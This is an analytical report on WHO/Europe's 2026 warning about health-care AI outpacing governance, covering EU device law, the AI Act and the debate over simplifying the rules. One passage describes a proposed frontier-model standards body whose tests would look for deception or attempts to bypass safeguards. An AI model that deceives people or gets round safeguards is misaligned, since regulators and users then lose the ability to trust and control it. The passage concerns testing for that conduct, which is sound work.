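# WHO/Europe's July 2026 warning that health care is adopting AI without adequate rules

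## What WHO/Europe said in Lisbon

On 15 July 2026, Hans Kluge, head of the World Health Organization's Regional Office for Europe (WHO/Europe), told a press conference in Lisbon that countries were adopting artificial intelligence (AI) in health care much faster than they were working out how to govern it. Health services across Europe use AI to help read medical images, answer patients' questions and take over some routine work from staff.

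Kluge (2026), in *Govern AI in health before the gaps become irreversible*, called this gap between deployment and governance "the defining challenge of AI in health right now". Deployment means the use of an AI tool in real care rather than research. Governance includes the laws, standards, guidance, training and monitoring that determine how clinicians and patients may use AI. Much of the argument over the warning is about which of these a country is short of when someone says it lacks governance.

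In Lisbon, Kluge gave figures to support a point he had been making for a while. Euronews' *We need to make sure AI does not harm* (2023) quoted him at an earlier WHO meeting, in Porto, as saying that "the real threat is the lack of regulation" and that governments had "to regulate without suffocating".

### The conference

Health ministers Ana Paula Martins of Portugal and Alexandre Padilha of Brazil joined Kluge at the press conference. It accompanied a two-day meeting, "Shaping AI in Health", which drew representatives of 37 countries from all six WHO regions. The Government of Portugal's *Lisbon to host WHO international conference on Artificial Intelligence in Health* lists India, Indonesia and Sri Lanka among the participants, alongside Portugal and Armenia. It also mentions that Portugal is bidding to host a WHO office for AI in health, which gave the hosts an interest in the subject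 looking important.

They also had an interest in AI looking promising. Martins opened the meeting by calling AI "a historic opportunity to strengthen health systems", according to the Government of Portugal's *Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026). The public health school of NOVA University Lisbon, which sent two staff members, described the meeting's purpose as turning political commitment into AI that works in practice (NOVA NSPH, 2026). Most of the programme dealt with how to bring AI into health systems properly, and the warning makes more sense in that context than as a call to stop.

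### The figures and the three requests

Kluge began by saying that 8% of countries in the region have a national AI strategy specifically for health care, as distinct from a general AI strategy. He contrasted this with how many countries already use AI in health care. Nearly two-thirds have AI-assisted diagnostics, software that helps clinicians detect or classify disease, most often in medical images. Half have introduced chatbots that patients use directly, for anything from booking an appointment to getting advice on symptoms.

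The remaining figures concerned how well countries had prepared. One in five countries teaches health professionals about AI before they qualify, and one in four trains them after they start work. Fewer than half have assessed whether their legal frameworks are adequate, and almost 40% have no ethical guidance on AI in health.

All these numbers come from a survey that 50 of the region's 53 countries answered. WHO/Europe timed the report for a ministerial meeting in Valletta on 19 November 2025, which it announced in *AI for Health and Care in Europe* (2025). David Novillo Ortiz, who runs WHO/Europe's work on data and AI, calculates the percentages out of 50 in *Leveraging artificial intelligence for better health in Europe*, so the 8% is four countries. A WHO/Europe press release on the 27 EU countries, which the online health forum HIFA reposted in *WHO/Europe report on the rapidly evolving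 use of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, dates the data to between June 2024 and March 2025. Kluge described the assessment as "recently completed", but the newest answers were some 16 months old when he read the results out, and both the use of AI and the rules for it may have changed since.

Kluge said "the technology is working" and pointed to the Portuguese city of Coimbra, where image analysis helps clinicians find chest diseases and broken bones faster. He also noted that 98% of countries name better patient care as their main reason for adopting AI. But he worried that the harm to people would grow the longer governance lagged, and he gave two ways this could happen. A biased algorithm could misdiagnose a patient, and a health worker who has learned to trust a system they cannot question could make mistakes outside their control. The second is close to what researchers call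 automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Both are plausible, but Kluge cited no specific patient or count of injuries in the speech, so the link he drew between missing rules and harm still needs evidence from elsewhere.

Kluge then made three requests. First, he said governance must keep pace with deployment, so every country that uses AI in health needs a strategy, training for the staff who use the tools, and liability standards, which settle who must pay when an AI system contributes to harm. He didn't say how many countries have such standards. Second, he asked countries to work together on this, which was the reason for bringing 37 of them to Lisbon. Third, he asked the Portuguese-speaking countries to build on their long-standing ties. WHO aims to launch a "Lusophone Cooperation Roadmap on AI and Health" with them at a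 summit in Brazil in 2028. He named Portugal, Brazil, Angola and Mozambique as partners, but only Portugal is in the WHO European Region, which his earlier figures covered.

### How the press reported it

Most coverage repeated the figures accurately but claimed more than Kluge had. In *Europe needs to catch up with the AI surge in hospitals*, Peseckyte wrote for Euronews that the tools are in place but the regulations are "nowhere to be found" in most countries, and attributed the warning to Kluge. He said that few countries have a health-specific strategy and that fewer than half have checked their laws, but his statement doesn't claim that most countries lack regulations. A country without a strategy or a legal review can still have binding law on medical software, as every EU member does.

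Accounts of the 2028 roadmap also differed. Peseckyte called it simply a roadmap on AI and health. Al Bayan's *"الصحة العالمية" تحذر من فجوة بين استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي بالمستشفيات الأوروبية* (2026), an Arabic report from the Emirati news agency WAM, described it as a comprehensive plan to help countries write policy and legislation. Al Bayan also wrote that two-thirds of the 53 countries use AI diagnostics and "half of these countries" use chatbots, which a reader could easily take to mean half of the two-thirds.

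The Next Web's *WHO warns Europe's AI health governance gap is becoming irreversible* described the roadmap correctly and noted that other outlets had not. The distinction matters because the region's 53 countries unanimously adopted their own roadmap, with a similar name, in October 2026, as the Dutch trade magazine ICT&health reported in *WHO-landen bereiken akkoord over routekaart voor AI in de zorg* (2026).

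The Next Web also made small mistakes. It wrote that most of the 53 health ministries "have not written anything down", which is hard to reconcile with Kluge's figure that almost 40% have no ethical guidance, since that implies roughly 60% have some. The word "irreversible" in the headline comes from the title of Kluge's statement but does not appear in the speech, and Kluge did not explain what would make the gap permanent.

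### What WHO/Europe can and cannot require

The WHO European Region has 53 countries and nearly a billion people. It runs from Iceland to Central Asia and includes Israel, Türkiye and all of Russia. Of the 53 countries, 27 belong to the European Union, so an average across the region mixes countries that share a large body of EU law with countries as different as Switzerland, Ukraine and Tajikistan.

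WHO/Europe serves all of them with a staff of public health, scientific and technical experts, who work from the main office in Copenhagen, five technical centres and country offices in 30 member states, according to WHO/Europe's *Organization*. Its governing body is the Regional Committee, where the health ministers of the 53 countries meet once a year for three days. According to WHO/Europe's *The WHO Regional Committee for Europe*, the ministers formulate regional policies, endorse new health initiatives, nominate the regional director every five years, and adopt resolutions that "steer the work of WHO/Europe and country offices". These resolutions do not change national law, and a government that votes for one and then does nothing faces no penalty.

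The country offices work the same way. WHO says its office in Romania answers the host country's requests for support with policy-making. So WHO/Europe can survey governments and publish the results, draft model guidance, train officials, and bring ministers together. At the launch of its AI advisory group, WHO/Europe said it had appointed ten outside experts, from 330 applicants, to advise the regional director. WHO/Europe cannot ban a product, inspect a hospital or order a ministry to write a strategy, so Kluge's statement that every country "needs" liability standards was a recommendation.

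The bodies that can compel anybody are national parliaments and regulators and, for 27 of the countries, the European Union.

### How an X-ray program reaches a patient

Take a program that reads X-rays and marks suspected fractures, and suppose that a firm wants to sell it to hospitals in the EU. (Outside the EU the steps are broadly similar, but the law at each of them varies from country to country.)

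During development, the first legal question is what the firm says the program is for. If the firm intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis, it is medical device software and device law covers it. A program that only books the X-ray appointment is not covered. The fracture reader falls under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, so the firm has to collect clinical evidence that it works. COMPAMED's *AI Medical Devices*, an article from a trade fair for medical suppliers, describes the standard as output that is accurate, reliable and clinically relevant.

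**Conformity assessment.** Before sale comes a check that the product meets the legal requirements. For riskier devices the firm cannot do this alone: an independent organisation, a notified body, has to examine the product and the paperwork. The EU's AI Act enters at the same point. GMP Publishing's *EU*, a summary of official guidance from June 2025, gives the two conditions that make a medical tool a high-risk AI system under the Act:

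1. The AI is the medical device itself, or a safety component of one.
2. Device law requires a notified body to assess that device.

The fracture reader is itself the device, so it meets the first condition. Whether it meets the second depends on its risk class under device law, and software that informs a diagnosis generally falls into a class that needs a notified body. That class determines whether the tool is high-risk under the AI Act, and the Act never changes the class.

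High-risk status under the AI Act brings duties on data, documentation, human oversight and monitoring. The consultancy OpenRegulatory notes in *MDCG 2025-6* (2026) that a maker can build these into the quality and documentation systems device law already requires, provided it meets both sets of requirements in full. The guidance itself, from the EU's coordination group for medical devices (MDCG, 2025), allows one notified body to assess the product under both laws. The EU is introducing the AI Act in stages, so a product on sale today may have passed only the device-law assessment.

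**Purchase.** A successful assessment lets the firm sell the program. It does not establish whether the program will perform well on a particular hospital's machines and patients, or whether the money would be better spent on another radiographer. Hospitals and health authorities decide that. This is the first step at which a health-specific AI strategy could make much difference, for example by setting out which problems deserve AI tools and what evidence buyers should demand. Most of Kluge's governance figures concern this step and the next, and they barely cover the checks before sale, where EU law is most detailed.

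**Clinical use.** A doctor in the emergency department now sees the program's mark on the image and has to decide whether to believe it. The AI Act's duty of human oversight is meant for this decision, but the maker can only design the program to allow oversight. A doctor in the hospital has to exercise it, and must know what kinds of fracture the program tends to miss and feel free to overrule it. Training and ethical guidance affect the doctor's decision, and so does automation bias. If the doctor sends a patient home with a broken wrist because the program marked nothing, liability rules decide whether the doctor, the hospital or the firm pays. Those rules apply after the harm, but expecting to pay gives a firm or hospital a reason to be careful much earlier.

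Device law requires makers to keep monitoring how their products perform after the sale, and the AI Act adds its own monitoring for high-risk systems. Hospitals can also run checks, and they are better placed to notice when a program does worse on their patients than it did in the maker's trials, but such local testing does not yet seem to be routine. A 2026 document from the Council of the EU describes a planned network of screening centres that would use AI tools for cancer and heart disease in everyday work, measure how they perform on site and keep monitoring them. The network is meant to reach every EU country by the end of 2029.

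## The case that rules must keep pace with use

Kluge's warning rests on an argument about what goes wrong when hospitals start using a program like the fracture reader before anyone has decided how to test it locally, who trains the staff and who is liable for mistakes. WHO/Europe has made this argument in pieces, mostly in a November 2025 press release and the Lisbon speech. Roughly, the argument is that AI trained on poor data gives wrong answers, staff are badly placed to catch them, and patients who are harmed have no clear redress. The public then loses trust in the health system, and these problems get harder to fix as the tools become part of ordinary care.

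The argument combines claims about cause and effect, predictions, and a judgment about what people deserve. These are worth separating because they need different kinds of support.

### WHO/Europe's argument, step by step

The argument starts with data. WHO/Europe's *Is your doctor's AI safe?* (2025) warned that if an AI system's data is "biased or incomplete, the AI's decisions will be too", and that missed diagnoses, incorrect treatments or unequal care could follow. For example, a program that detects fractures learns from old X-rays that radiologists have labelled. If few of those X-rays came from elderly patients with thin bones, the program has had little chance to learn what a break looks like in them, and it will tend to miss more of their fractures.

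Alain Labrique, WHO's director of data, digital health, analytics and AI, made a similar point at a summit in Geneva the week before the Lisbon meeting. According to Health Policy Watch's *As Artificial Intelligence Drives Health Innovations, UN Agencies Launch Joint Strategic Guidelines*, he said that the models countries import have often been trained on data from people in rich countries who don't resemble the patients the models will be used on. Another speaker there, the geneticist Alireza Haghighi, said that about 90% of the world's genomic data comes from people of European descent. That is a bigger problem for Africa than for most of the WHO European Region, though it also matters for the region's Central Asian countries.

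But "will be too" is an overstatement. The missing patients must differ in a way that matters for the task, and a doctor must overlook the program's error before it hurts anybody. Researchers can measure how often both happen, but the release gave no rate.

The next question is whether a doctor would overlook the error. In Lisbon, Kluge spoke of health workers who learn to trust a system "they can't interrogate". *Artificial intelligence is reshaping health systems*, a WHO/Europe text republished by UNRIC, the UN's information centre for Western Europe, adds that clinicians "remain legally and ethically responsible" for decisions they make with technology they may not fully understand. A reader could accept the value judgment that blaming such staff would be unfair without accepting the causal claim that they will let more errors through, or believing that more patients will be harmed.

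The causal claim depends on what "understand" means. Hardly anyone can explain why a neural network marked a particular spot on an X-ray, and doctors already prescribe drugs whose mechanism nobody has fully worked out. Doctors need a record of when the program fails. Training can pass that record on if the maker or the hospital has collected it, but otherwise a course on AI won't help much.

Novillo Ortiz of WHO/Europe also described the opposite effect in the 2025 release, saying that without clear legal standards "clinicians may be reluctant to rely on AI tools". Depending on the doctor or the tool, missing rules could lead to too much trust, which lets errors through, or too little, which leaves a useful program unused. The argument alone doesn't establish whether missing rules raise or lower trust overall.

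His other worry was that patients "may have no clear path for recourse if something goes wrong". WHO/Europe found that 8% of countries have liability standards for AI in health, which is the figure Kluge left out in Lisbon. The reasoning is causal again. In a policy brief of November 2026, whose abstract appears in Latest Health News' *Artificial intelligence and liability in health systems across the WHO European region* (2026), WHO argued that the complexity of AI systems can make it difficult for patients to prove fault and causation. The reason to care is mostly a value judgment, that somebody hurt by a medical decision is owed an answer and perhaps money, whether or not paying them makes the next patient safer. (Ordinary negligence and product law can still apply where no AI-specific standard exists, so 8% is not the share of countries in which a patient can sue.)

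Kluge used the present tense when he said that all of this "erodes public trust in health systems more broadly", but he cited no polling, so the claim is really a prediction. A wrong diagnosis lowers trust only if the patient finds out about it and learns that AI had a part in it, and many never will. But one well-publicised failure could put people off tools that had nothing to do with it. Even people who mainly want faster adoption have reason to worry about that. Ricardo Baptista Leite runs HealthAI, a Geneva non-profit that helps governments regulate medical AI, and Health Policy Watch quoted him as saying that "innovation will move at the speed of trust".

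The claim that gaps become harder to close once tools are built into care is also a prediction, and WHO/Europe has offered the least support for it. Kluge did not explain "irreversible", but one can infer some of the reasoning. A hospital that has bought a program, connected it to its patient records and cut a radiology post because of it will find it awkward to stop using it. In 2025, WHO/Europe listed "erosion of clinician skills" among the risks, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Stronger safeguards needed as AI healthcare grows, says WHO Europe* (2025). If doctors get worse at reading X-rays unaided, switching the program off becomes dangerous in itself.

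These are decent reasons to expect that regulating late will be worse than regulating early, but they don't show that the gap between use and rules is permanent. Governments often regulate products that are already in use, and a maker can update software in a thousand hospitals far more easily than it can recall a hip implant.

Even if every step of the argument holds, it leaves out the option of not using AI. When Kluge warns of the rising "human cost" of late rules, he is comparing AI under good rules with AI under poor ones. A health minister deciding whether to hold a tool back until the rules are ready has to compare AI under poor rules with no AI at all. If the fracture reader helps more patients than it hurts, delaying it also does harm, and Kluge himself said that patients in Coimbra were "receiving better care today because of AI".

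### The Knowledge Community

One WHO/Europe project did take a position on that comparison. Between October and December 2025, the office ran a five-week structured online discussion, called a Knowledge Community, among researchers, policy-makers and digital health experts from 105 countries. WHO published the proceedings as *Report of the Knowledge Community on responsible artificial intelligence in health*, and UNRIC published WHO/Europe's summary as *Progress on AI in health should be determined by strength of governance*.

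The participants concluded that responsible progress should be measured by how ready a country is to govern AI, not by how fast it deploys it. They thought the main obstacle was weak institutions rather than the technology, and named fragmented and biased data, unclear accountability and poor AI literacy as the most persistent barriers. They wanted health systems to keep examining a tool's ethics for as long as they use it, and sometimes to delay or reject one they cannot govern responsibly.

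They also agreed on five urgent priorities: governance, data, validation, workforce capacity, and participation by patients, communities and frontline staff. In their view, delaying work on these could pose a greater risk than delaying adoption of the technology.

That is an answer to the minister's question, but an online discussion is a poor way to reach it. It requires estimates of how many patients a tool harms under weak rules and how many go without a better diagnosis while everybody waits for stronger ones. The answer probably also varies a lot between, for example, a program that spots strokes on a scan and a chatbot that advises on rashes.

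WHO/Europe noted that the participants were not a statistically representative sample and that their views are not necessarily WHO's formal position. Academics were the largest group, followed by the private sector, government and health authorities, and non-governmental organisations. Patients are not listed as a group, even though the participants made patient participation a priority, but some may have come through the non-governmental organisations. People who sign up for five weeks of discussion about "responsible AI" probably already think governance matters. The figure of 105 countries reflects only geographic spread, since a country counts the same whether it had one participant or fifty.

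A consultation like this is useful for finding problems. People who build, buy or study these tools know where things go wrong, and they may raise matters that no one thought to include in a questionnaire for ministries. But a consultation cannot show how common the problems are or how much harm they do. Whether readiness should be the measure of progress is a value judgment, on which the participants have no more authority than anyone else. Measuring readiness also has a practical drawback, because a country with an excellent strategy and no AI in its hospitals would score very well. Patient outcomes would be a better measure, if countries collected the data.

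### What the health professions and the academies want

Other organisations also want stronger rules, though for somewhat different reasons. The World Health Professions Alliance (WHPA) represents 47 million dentists, nurses, pharmacists, physicians and physiotherapists. It addressed the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's member states, on 23 May 2026 (*WHA79 Individual Statement*, 2026). In the full text, *Harmonization of regulatory approaches, governance and standards*, the alliance called for rules under which licensed professionals "retain final clinical authority", with clear and harmonised standards for accountability and liability. It also asked for bias checks before deployment, AI education for the workforce, and full protection of patient confidentiality.

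Whether clinicians should have final authority is mostly a value judgment, and the professions have an obvious stake in it. Final authority settles who decides but doesn't ensure that they decide well, since a doctor can still go along with a wrong mark on an X-ray. It also makes the doctor a convenient person to blame, which may be why the alliance asked for authority and liability standards in the same sentence.

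The European Academies' Science Advisory Council (EASAC) and the Federation of European Academies of Medicine (FEAM) had worked on the subject since 2024, and on 30 September 2026 they launched a joint report by 22 scientists, *AI in European Healthcare*. Its central demand is that health systems treat AI like any other health care measure, which means that someone has to prove its benefits, understand its risks and keep monitoring its performance.

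EASAC's launch notice, *"AI in European Healthcare" Report Launched*, lists ten recommendations. The academies want policymakers to require evaluation of a tool's net benefit before and after deployment, counting clinical outcomes, safety, security, equity, quality of life and cost-effectiveness. This goes well beyond the current check before sale. They also call for independent auditing, for telling patients when AI is involved in their care, and for trying tools out in regulatory sandboxes (supervised tests under controlled conditions) before wider use. Luis Martí-Bonmatí, one of the working group's chairs, added that health systems must avoid depending on individual technology providers, which would make tools somewhat easier to remove.

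André Knottnerus, the other chair, said that AI is entering practice "faster than many health systems can independently evaluate, govern and monitor". Kluge made a similar claim, but he counted strategies, legal reviews and training courses. The word "independently" matters because the academies are asking whether anyone other than a tool's maker has checked that it works. A country could have everything on Kluge's list without any such check.

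EASAC overstates the existing law in one place by writing that the AI Act "classifies the health sector as high-risk". The Act classifies only particular AI systems within the sector that way.

The professions and the academies could come into conflict. Suppose a program sorted normal chest X-rays from abnormal ones more reliably by itself than with a doctor checking its work. Under the academies' main test, that evidence would count in favour of letting the program work alone, but under the alliance's principle it would make no difference, however good it was.

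Poorer countries have a different demand. Health Policy Watch's *As WHO Debates Global AI Regulation, States Clash Over 'Data Sovereignty'* describes a meeting of WHO's Executive Board at which low- and middle-income countries warned that rapid deployment could speed up the extraction of their data and increase inequality. They wanted to protect "data sovereignty", roughly a country's control over data about its own people. A thoroughly tested fracture reader might satisfy the academies but not meet this demand, if a foreign firm had built it from a poor country's X-rays and given that country nothing in return.

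### Health ministries and general AI rules

Another complaint in Lisbon was that health ministries have no part in drafting general rules for AI. Labrique cited *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* by Demis Hassabis, chief executive of the AI company Google DeepMind, which had come out on 14 July 2026, the day before Kluge's press conference. Hassabis proposes that the United States set up a standards body for "frontier" models (the most capable general-purpose systems), along the lines of the industry-funded regulator that oversees American stockbrokers.

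Companies would at first share their models with the body voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Later, a model would have to pass the body's tests before anyone could deploy it in the US market. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological threats and other high-risk areas, and would look for signs of deception or attempts to bypass safeguards.

Hassabis never mentions health ministries, hospitals or patients. He cites medicine as one of the benefits of AI and biology as one of the dangers. In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he described a board with a majority of independent members, including winners of the Turing Award (computing's best-known prize). The other members would come from industry, government and open-source projects. He had already briefed the Trump administration, other AI companies' leaders and European officials.

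Labrique's complaint is accurate about this document, but the document is an odd example of the problem. It is one executive's proposal for national security tests, and a health ministry has little to add on whether a model could help somebody attack a power grid. Hassabis would also exempt every model below the frontier, including specialised programs like the fracture reader.

Still, the White House took an interest quickly. Three days after Hassabis published his idea, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal on the same template, as Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy recount in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the proposal. Hassabis hopes the American body will be the starting point for international standards. If it is, anyone not involved from the beginning may find it hard to join later.

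The complaint is strongest for chatbots. Patients can ask about their symptoms using the same general-purpose models that Hassabis wants to test, and a model could pass every test he lists and still give dangerous advice about chest pain. Health ministries could therefore reasonably ask for a seat on such a body, or they could insist on doing the medical testing themselves.

The complaint fits the EU less well. The EU's coordination group for medical devices helped to work out how the AI Act applies to medical software. The European Commission's health department has a policy officer for AI in health care, who was on the programme at the academies' launch alongside an official from the EU AI Office's unit for health and life sciences. In the wider region, 33 countries have a general AI strategy and four have one for health, according to *Governance of artificial intelligence for health systems,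 WHO European Region* (Adib, Letchford and colleagues, 2026), which Kluge co-wrote. Those numbers are consistent with health ministries having been left out, but they don't show whether the ministries helped to write the 33 general strategies.

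## The case for simpler rules and faster adoption

WHO/Europe issued its warning while the EU was debating whether health care had too many rules for AI. On 15 July 2026, the day Kluge spoke in Lisbon, groups representing consumers, doctors, pharmacists and hospitals wrote to the European Commission to oppose its plan to take medical devices out of most of the AI Act. The device industry had wanted a similar change for years.

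People who want simpler rules or faster adoption make two independent arguments. The legal argument is that Europe already regulates medical AI heavily, and that overlapping duties and a shortage of notified bodies keep good tools from patients. The argument about delay is that late diagnoses, waiting lists and staff shortages hurt people now, so holding back a useful tool also harms people.

### Two laws for one product

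MedTech Europe's *Digital Omnibus Consultation* (2026), the medical technology trade association's response to the Commission, makes the fullest version of the legal argument. Device law already requires manufacturers to manage risk over a product's whole life, and they have an established international standard for doing so. The AI Act adds its own risk-management duties, and Europe's standards bodies have yet to finish the accompanying standards. MedTech Europe fears that the two sets of rules will diverge, forcing firms to duplicate work or face conflicting requirements.

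This would probably hurt patients most directly by delaying updates. The maker of the fracture reader might discover that its program misses breaks in elderly patients and retrain it on more of their X-rays. Under device law, the firm can use long-standing guidance on "significant change" to determine whether a notified body has to look at the new version. The AI Act has a different test, "substantial modification". If the firm can't tell what both tests require, it may wait for advice or a second assessment while hospitals keep using the worse version.

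It is also unclear who will do the assessing. BVMed, the German device makers' association, counted 51 notified bodies under device law in *Simplification* (2025) and asked for at least 24 more months to prepare for the AI Act. According to BVMed's *AI Omnibus and MDR Revision* (2026), notified bodies authorised under the AI Act were still unavailable by March 2026, as were national authorities and technical standards. BSI (2026), a British testing and certification group, pointed out that regulators had assessed the staff of device-law bodies for their competence in medical devices, not in the risks of AI. MedTech Europe adds that experts in both are scarce and that other industries want them too.

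Its remedy is to move medical devices from one section of the AI Act's first annex to another. Products in Section A, where devices are now, must meet both the AI Act's high-risk duties and their own product law. The technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2026) explains that AI requirements apply to Section B products once the EU has written them into the product law, and insists that "we are not asking for deregulation". Writing for MedTech Europe, Olbrechts (2026) makes the same case in *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, using the example of software that helps pathologists detect cancer. Its maker must already prove clinical validity and monitor safety after sale, so a separate AI assessment would repeat the process "without adding a single meaningful patient safety check".

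All these associations represent firms that pay for assessments and can't sell a product until it passes. COCIR (2024), which represents makers of medical imaging and health IT, raised the same objections before the AI Act was final. The objections may still be right, and manufacturers are well placed to notice when two laws require the same document. But they have little reason to point out when an extra requirement is worth the effort.

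Bitkom (2026), the German digital industry's association, says medical device law pushes low-risk software into higher risk classes, and that software under "meaningful human oversight" shouldn't automatically be placed in them. This proposal relies on doctors to catch the software's mistakes, and automation bias is a reason to doubt that they reliably will. A lower class could also take a tool out of the AI Act's high-risk category.

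### The Commission's reasons

The European Commission has better evidence than the associations, though mostly about device law in general. According to its *Executive Summary of the Evaluation* (2025), the 2017 device regulations strengthened safety requirements and oversight for patients, but they also imposed disproportionate costs, especially on small firms and makers of niche products, and reduced the availability of devices. The Commission acknowledged that it had limited data for weighing costs against benefits.

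The European Commission's *Cost-savings* (2025) explains how this happens. Europe has more than 38,000 device manufacturers, 90% of them small or medium-sized. Notified bodies audit them every year and periodically re-certify their products whether or not anything has gone wrong, which takes staff away from assessing new devices. The Commission proposes audits every two years where nobody has identified a concern, and a lighter periodic review in place of re-certification. The proposal would also let a manufacturer agree a plan for several changes in advance, which would help the firm that wants to retrain its fracture reader.

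The largest saving it describes on clinical evidence, about €245 million a year, would come from letting makers rely more on data from similar devices, computer models and routine care. The European Consumer Organisation (BEUC, 2026) objects that an "equivalent" device should have the same biological and clinical characteristics, not similar ones.

None of the 19 detailed calculations behind the Commission's estimates is devoted to the AI Act, and the evaluation stops at the end of 2024. Together the documents make a decent case that device law is slow and expensive. They say very little about how much worse the AI Act would make it. They could hardly do so, because the Act's high-risk duties have not yet applied to any medical device, and EU legislators agreed in May 2026 to postpone them until August 2028. If Europe's rules have kept a good tool from patients so far, device law is the likelier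 culprit. (A firm deciding what to develop now may still be put off by what it expects in 2028.)

The European Commission has a political stake in Europe's device market, which is worth about €170 billion. It cites Mario Draghi's 2024 report on EU competitiveness among its reasons for the proposal. In its *Study on Artificial Intelligence in healthcare dissects digital health technologies in Europe* (2026), the Commission calls health care a priority for its AI Office because of "AI innovation and competitiveness".

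Industry nearly secured the move to Section B in spring 2026. The European Parliament backed it in March, but the governments in the Council did not, and their position prevailed. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) notes somewhat bitterly that industrial AI received an exemption after pressure from Germany but medical devices did not. The association then turned to the revision of device law, in which the Commission had already proposed the same move.

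### Duplication or protection

The groups were writing about that revision on 15 July. In BEUC's *The AI Act must keep regulating AI-embedded medical devices* (2026), they argue that the Commission would be removing protections rather than duplication, because the AI Act already lets a manufacturer combine most of the paperwork. The manufacturer can use the same documents and notified body for both laws, make a single declaration of conformity, and report serious incidents through the existing device system.

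This addresses Olbrechts' pathology example well, since the firm shouldn't need a wholly separate assessment. It does little to address the complaint about updates, because the two laws define a change differently, and it doesn't increase the number of experts.

The German Medical Association's (2026) criticism is harder for industry to dismiss, because the association has wanted device law amended since 2022 and welcomes most of the Commission's proposal. Its main objection concerns the "deployer", the AI Act's term for anyone who uses a system professionally, such as a hospital. The Act requires deployers to assign people to oversee a high-risk system, control its input data, and monitor and report incidents. Device law has no such concept. If devices moved to Section B, the hospital that bought the fracture reader would no longer have these duties unless the EU added them to device law.

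The Commission would only have to "take into account" the high-risk requirements when it wrote new rules for devices. The German Medical Association wants to change this to "include" and to name human oversight and deployers' duties explicitly. It also wants the old requirements to stay in force until the replacements are ready. MedTech Europe says devices would "remain fully subject" to the AI Act's requirements, but that depends on what the Commission writes and when. Health Action International, a group that campaigns on access to medicines, calls the likely result a "dangerous regulatory gap". Olbrechts acknowledges the transition risk and asks the Commission to move quickly.

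Some of the critics have commercial interests too. The signatories of an earlier letter, BEUC's *Open Joint Letter on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), include TÜV Verband and the TIC Council, which represent companies that sell testing and certification. The letter argued that taking products out of Section A would complicate the law, because legislators would have to put AI requirements back into around twelve separate laws. This is a fair point about the whole package but a weaker one about medical devices alone, which fall under only two of those laws.

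The Commission wants to drop the rule that manufacturers must have enough financial cover to pay for harm from defective devices. The German Medical Association replies that if checks before sale become lighter, patients need stronger claims to compensation after an injury, and it suggests compulsory insurance. It cites the scandal over faulty PIP breast implants, in which French patients received compensation because French law required the maker to be insured, but the insurance did not cover patients elsewhere.

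The OECD's recommendations offer a compromise: shared notified-body expertise, consolidated guidance and, where feasible, a single technical dossier. These would remove much of the duplication without first lifting the duties. There seems to be a strong case for merging the paperwork and aligning the definitions, but only a weak one for moving devices to Section B before the new requirements exist.

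### The cost of waiting

The argument against delay would hold even if every rule were perfectly drafted. The most detailed source for it is the European Commission's *Study on the deployment of AI in healthcare* (2025), which the consultancies PwC and Open Evidence wrote for the Commission's health department. They expect people aged 65 and over to make up nearly 30% of the EU's population by 2050, up from 21% in 2023. Twenty EU countries reported a shortage of doctors in 2022 and 2023, and the consultancies cite a WHO projection that the EU will be short of 4.1 million health workers by 2030.

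The consultants describe the deployment of AI in clinical practice as "slow", while Kluge says it is moving much faster than governance. Both could be right, because Kluge's figures record only whether a country uses a type of tool at all. A country with one hospital using AI diagnostics counts the same as one where every hospital does.

The study collects examples of hospitals that saved time with AI:

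- In the Swedish region of Halland, a program that flags blood clots in the lungs on CT scans helped cut the average time to treatment from about 28 hours to one.
- An English hospital trust that used AI to predict missed appointments, and offered back-up bookings, reduced non-attendance by 30% in six months and saw 1,910 more patients.
- Hospitals in Vestre Viken, Norway, saved more than 100 days of waiting across 10,000 patients, and 15 consultations with a doctor every day.

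The Swedish result is the most impressive, because a clot in the lung can kill within hours. The Norwegian total comes to only about a quarter of an hour per patient, and the consultations probably matter more. How much a hospital gains also depends on how slow it was before. With the same kind of clot-finding tool, the University of Alabama cut its turnaround time from 54 minutes to 45, while a Dutch cancer centre cut its time from more than five days to an hour and a half.

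These are mostly before-and-after comparisons, and other things may have changed in the hospitals at the same time. The consultants themselves warn that published work may favour successful deployments. Few tools have been tested in a randomised trial like the Swedish one on AI-supported mammography.

### Who expects what from AI

The study also asked developers, hospital representatives and health professionals which uses of AI they expected to transform care most. Respondents could name more than one.

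| Use of AI | Health professionals | Hospital representatives | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative support | 71% | 88% | 61% |
| AI-assisted diagnostics | 57% | 59% | 78% |
| Predicting how a patient's illness will develop | 35% | 47% | 64% |
| Surgery and medical robotics | 20% | 25% | 28% |

Developers were most confident about diagnostics, but the health professionals who would have to use the tools were more interested in getting rid of paperwork. The professionals said they spent between 20% and 60% of their time on administration.

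Only 36 developers and 51 health professionals answered the question, though, and a gap of 21 percentage points between groups that small is near the limit of what chance could produce. The 51 health professionals had all rated their own knowledge of AI as solid or advanced, so they don't represent the average doctor or nurse. Both groups were also giving their expectations, which don't measure how well the tools perform.

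In interviews, one UK clinician called many tools, particularly in radiology, "solutions looking for a problem". A hospital representative in Japan worried that reviewing an AI program's false alarms would give radiologists more work. But another UK clinician thought AI already excelled at yes-or-no tasks such as finding fractures.

A much larger survey comes from Philips, which makes medical scanners and AI software for them. Of nearly 2,000 health professionals, 46% feared missed chances for early diagnosis if health care did not adopt AI, and 42% worried about a growing backlog of patients, according to 24x7, a trade magazine for hospital equipment staff. Philips' chief innovation officer, Shez Partovi, told Medical Device Network that AI could double patient capacity by 2030. The survey shows that many clinicians worry about the harm from waiting, but it doesn't measure that harm, and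 Philips would profit from faster adoption.

### What holds hospitals back

The Commission's study only partly supports the argument that regulation delays adoption. Complex regulatory approval was a significant obstacle for 21 of 32 developers, 14 of 25 hospital representatives and 23 of 47 health professionals. But moving devices to Section B would not fix outdated IT or AI tools that don't work with hospitals' existing systems, each of which was cited by 68% of hospital representatives.

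The survey took place in the summer of 2024, just after the EU adopted the AI Act, so the complaints about approval can't reflect experience of complying with it. Uncertainty about the rules may do as much damage as the rules themselves. The consultants report that some hospitals delay using AI while they seek legal advice, or avoid it because they fear breaking the law.

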